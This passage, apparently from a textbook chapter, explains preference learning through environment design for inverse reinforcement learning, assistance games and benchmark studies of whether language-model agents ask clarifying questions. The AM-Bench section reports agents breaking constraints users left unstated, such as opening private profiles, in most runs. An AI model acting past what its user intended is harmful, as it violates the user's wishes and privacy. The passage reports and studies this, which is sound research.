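The learner needs far fewer demonstrations if it can choose the tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method like Amin and Singh's gambles, except that the learner adjusts a task reward, rather than the odds, until the person is nearly indifferent between staying in a state and moving to a fixed reference state. Seven demonstrations are enough to find every component of θ to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states, but each demonstration must again show the person's choice in every state.

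Varying task rewards can also replace varying the environment. Suppose the courier's expert always works at p = 0.5, but a dispatcher can add a bonus b to the risky route. The expert takes that route when 0.5x + b is more than 4, so varying b reveals x just as well as varying p. But if every policy visits the same states equally often, no bonus can reveal anything.

A learner often can't choose any task it likes, but it may be able to move some obstacles or pick from a list of test sites. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose choosing the environment where the learner's current beliefs serve it worst. For each available environment T, the learner finds the policy π with the lowest average regret over its posterior. It then asks for demonstrations in the environment where even that policy has high regret:

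max over T of [ min over π of E(regret of π in T) ].

If this number is zero, planning for the average reward under the posterior is optimal in every available environment.

Suppose the courier considers every x from 5 to 12 equally likely. The lowest average regret the courier can achieve is 0.11 at p = 0.4, 0.32 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0.9. This minimum is largest, at 0.41, when p = 0.47, where the two routes tie at the mean of x. Watching the expert at that p shows whether x is above or below 8.5. The rule also avoids impossible environments, because no policy has any regret when none can achieve anything.

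Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the rule in a small maze with three goals and several strips of lava. An expert who always works in the same maze walks to the nearest goal every time, so the learner never finds out about the others. With their method, the learner moved the obstacles between rounds and located all three goals after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Placing obstacles at random failed to reveal all the goals and sometimes made the maze unsolvable.

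They also tested a version for larger problems, which uses separate reward estimates from each environment in place of a posterior. Every learner received 50 demonstrations. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards in environments that no learner had seen, with different walls, bodies or gravity. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random behaviour:

| Source of the demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
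|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by the rule | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| Random environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| One environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |

Using several environments usually helped. The advantage of choosing them carefully is less certain, since random choice did slightly better in two of the four tasks and the margins of error are wide. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, because the copied behaviour happened to work in all the altered environments. Careful choice also takes more computation, because the number of policies the learner must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

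By practising in chosen environments, the learner can make some of its mistakes before they matter, but it learns nothing about differences that don't show up in any of those environments.

### Acting and asking in one plan

These learners separate finding out what a person wants from acting on it, or at least wait for a correction before they learn. Rohin Shah, lead author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), argued on the podcast TalkRL that a single plan should cover both learning and acting. His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

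A system that learns the reward first and then passes it to a separate planner can't form this plan. Its planner can't ask questions, so it has no reason to wait for an answer. Shah adds that alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting doesn't solve the problem, because the planner still doesn't take future answers into account.

In the alternative, which he calls assistance, the person is part of the robot's environment and acts on a reward that the robot tries to maximise but can't see. Asking a question is an ordinary action, worth taking only if the robot expects the answer to improve what it does later. If the robot must finish communicating before it acts, assistance is equivalent to ordinary reward learning.

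A robot that predicts what it will be doing, as well as learning the reward, can leave irrelevant questions until later. Shah imagines a household robot that instead tries to learn Alice's whole reward as soon as she switches it on. It starts with a sensible question about when she likes to have dinner, then asks what colour she would paint her house and where she would want to hide if aliens landed. All three answers are part of her reward, but a robot that predicted its tasks could skip the last question unless an alien landing seemed likely.

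Suppose both of the courier's routes share a road up to a fork, where a sign shows whether p is 0.5 or 0.9 that day. If p is 0.9, the courier takes the risky route without asking anything. If p is 0.5, it phones to ask whether x is above 8, which raises its expected return from 4.25 to 4.57. If the courier could only ask questions at the depot, it would have to ask before it knew whether the answer mattered.

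The robot can also learn from what the person does during the task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch a mixing bowl. A system with separate stages would watch her make the whole pie and help only the next time.

Keeping options open partly solves the problem of the absent human, but only when waiting does little harm. A crust will keep until the evening, but a car approaching a junction has to turn or go straight on, and the courier has to guess if nobody answers its call. An assistant that postpones a question also risks the person being unavailable when it needs the answer. For situations that are urgent and hard to undo, such as a gas leak, it makes sense to ask in advance even though the answer will probably never be needed.

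The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process like Boutilier's, but the system now plans its physical actions as well as its questions. An optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward Alice might have and update them all whenever she acts. Shah said that the paper examined what an optimal assistant would do and didn't try to work out how to build one.

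Others have since worked on this problem, known as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that the assistant doesn't initially know. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method for solving such games at a larger scale. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, where the assistant sees the person's actions but not the information behind them. They measure the total return lost compared with the best joint policies in hindsight. Unlike a count of surprises, this total reflects the size of each mistake, but a small total can still come mostly from one bad decision.

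### Whether language-model agents ask

Language-model agents already face many of these decisions because people's instructions are incomplete. They don't calculate the value of each question exactly, so researchers have to measure how often they ask.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a paper from May 2026, tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, which they could ask the user about through a tool. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and 50% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Asking late is sensible if the work so far doesn't depend on the answer, as with the pie crust, but otherwise the agent may have to start again. Newer models have since replaced all three.

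Training can make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions. It was also right about whether to ask 84% of the time on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. The second figure is needed because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the vague ones. *ADAPT* (2025) trains agents to ask about a user's preferences during household-style tasks, and *LHAW* (2026) measures how much each question improves the result. That improvement is a better guide than the number of questions, because an agent can ask often and still miss what matters.

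The most worrying evidence is about what agents fail to ask. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, one version of a scheduling task leaves out the instruction not to open certain private profiles. They tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in 20,160 runs with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools.

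When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and got no reply. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints the user intended fell by 73.0 points.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. For every run in which an agent asked, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have allowed agents to complete much of the unfinished work but would have left most of the constraint violations in place, probably because an unclear goal stops an agent from working, while an unstated constraint doesn't. The test is severe, since an agent can't be expected to guess every rule a user leaves out, but the user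 still wants those rules followed. The estimated gains also varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers may be able to improve the results without retraining a model.

### When nothing seems to be missing

An agent that doesn't realise a decision depends on something unknown has no reason to ask about it. This problem affects every method of learning on demand and is worst when the relevant feature is missing from the agent's model.

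Suppose a good trip is worth 11 when the customer is at home and 7 when they are out, but the courier's model has a single value x for both cases and doesn't record whether the customer is at home. At p = 0.45, the courier starts with the sure route. The customer is at home, so the person corrects the courier, which concludes that x is above 9.11. The next day the customer is out. The courier takes the risky route at the same p and loses 0.85. The person's new correction implies that x is below 8.67, so no value of x fits both corrections.

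The limit of five surprises no longer holds, because it depended on some fixed x explaining every correction. Whichever route the courier sticks to, it will keep being wrong on some days. The contradictory corrections at least reveal the problem, unless the learner attributes them to human error.

Once the learner detects the problem, it needs a new feature. Getting one is difficult for a robot in someone's home, according to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues. Methods that learn a reward with deep neural networks need more data than one user can provide, while older methods need someone to specify in advance what the reward depends on. Asking the user specifically about the missing feature takes less data than the deep methods and less advance specification than the older ones.

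Corrections can reveal a missing feature only after the agent has acted or proposed an action, and only if someone objects. If the courier's new drones annoy people who never see its proposals, the courier will receive no contradictory corrections and have no reason to ask about noise.
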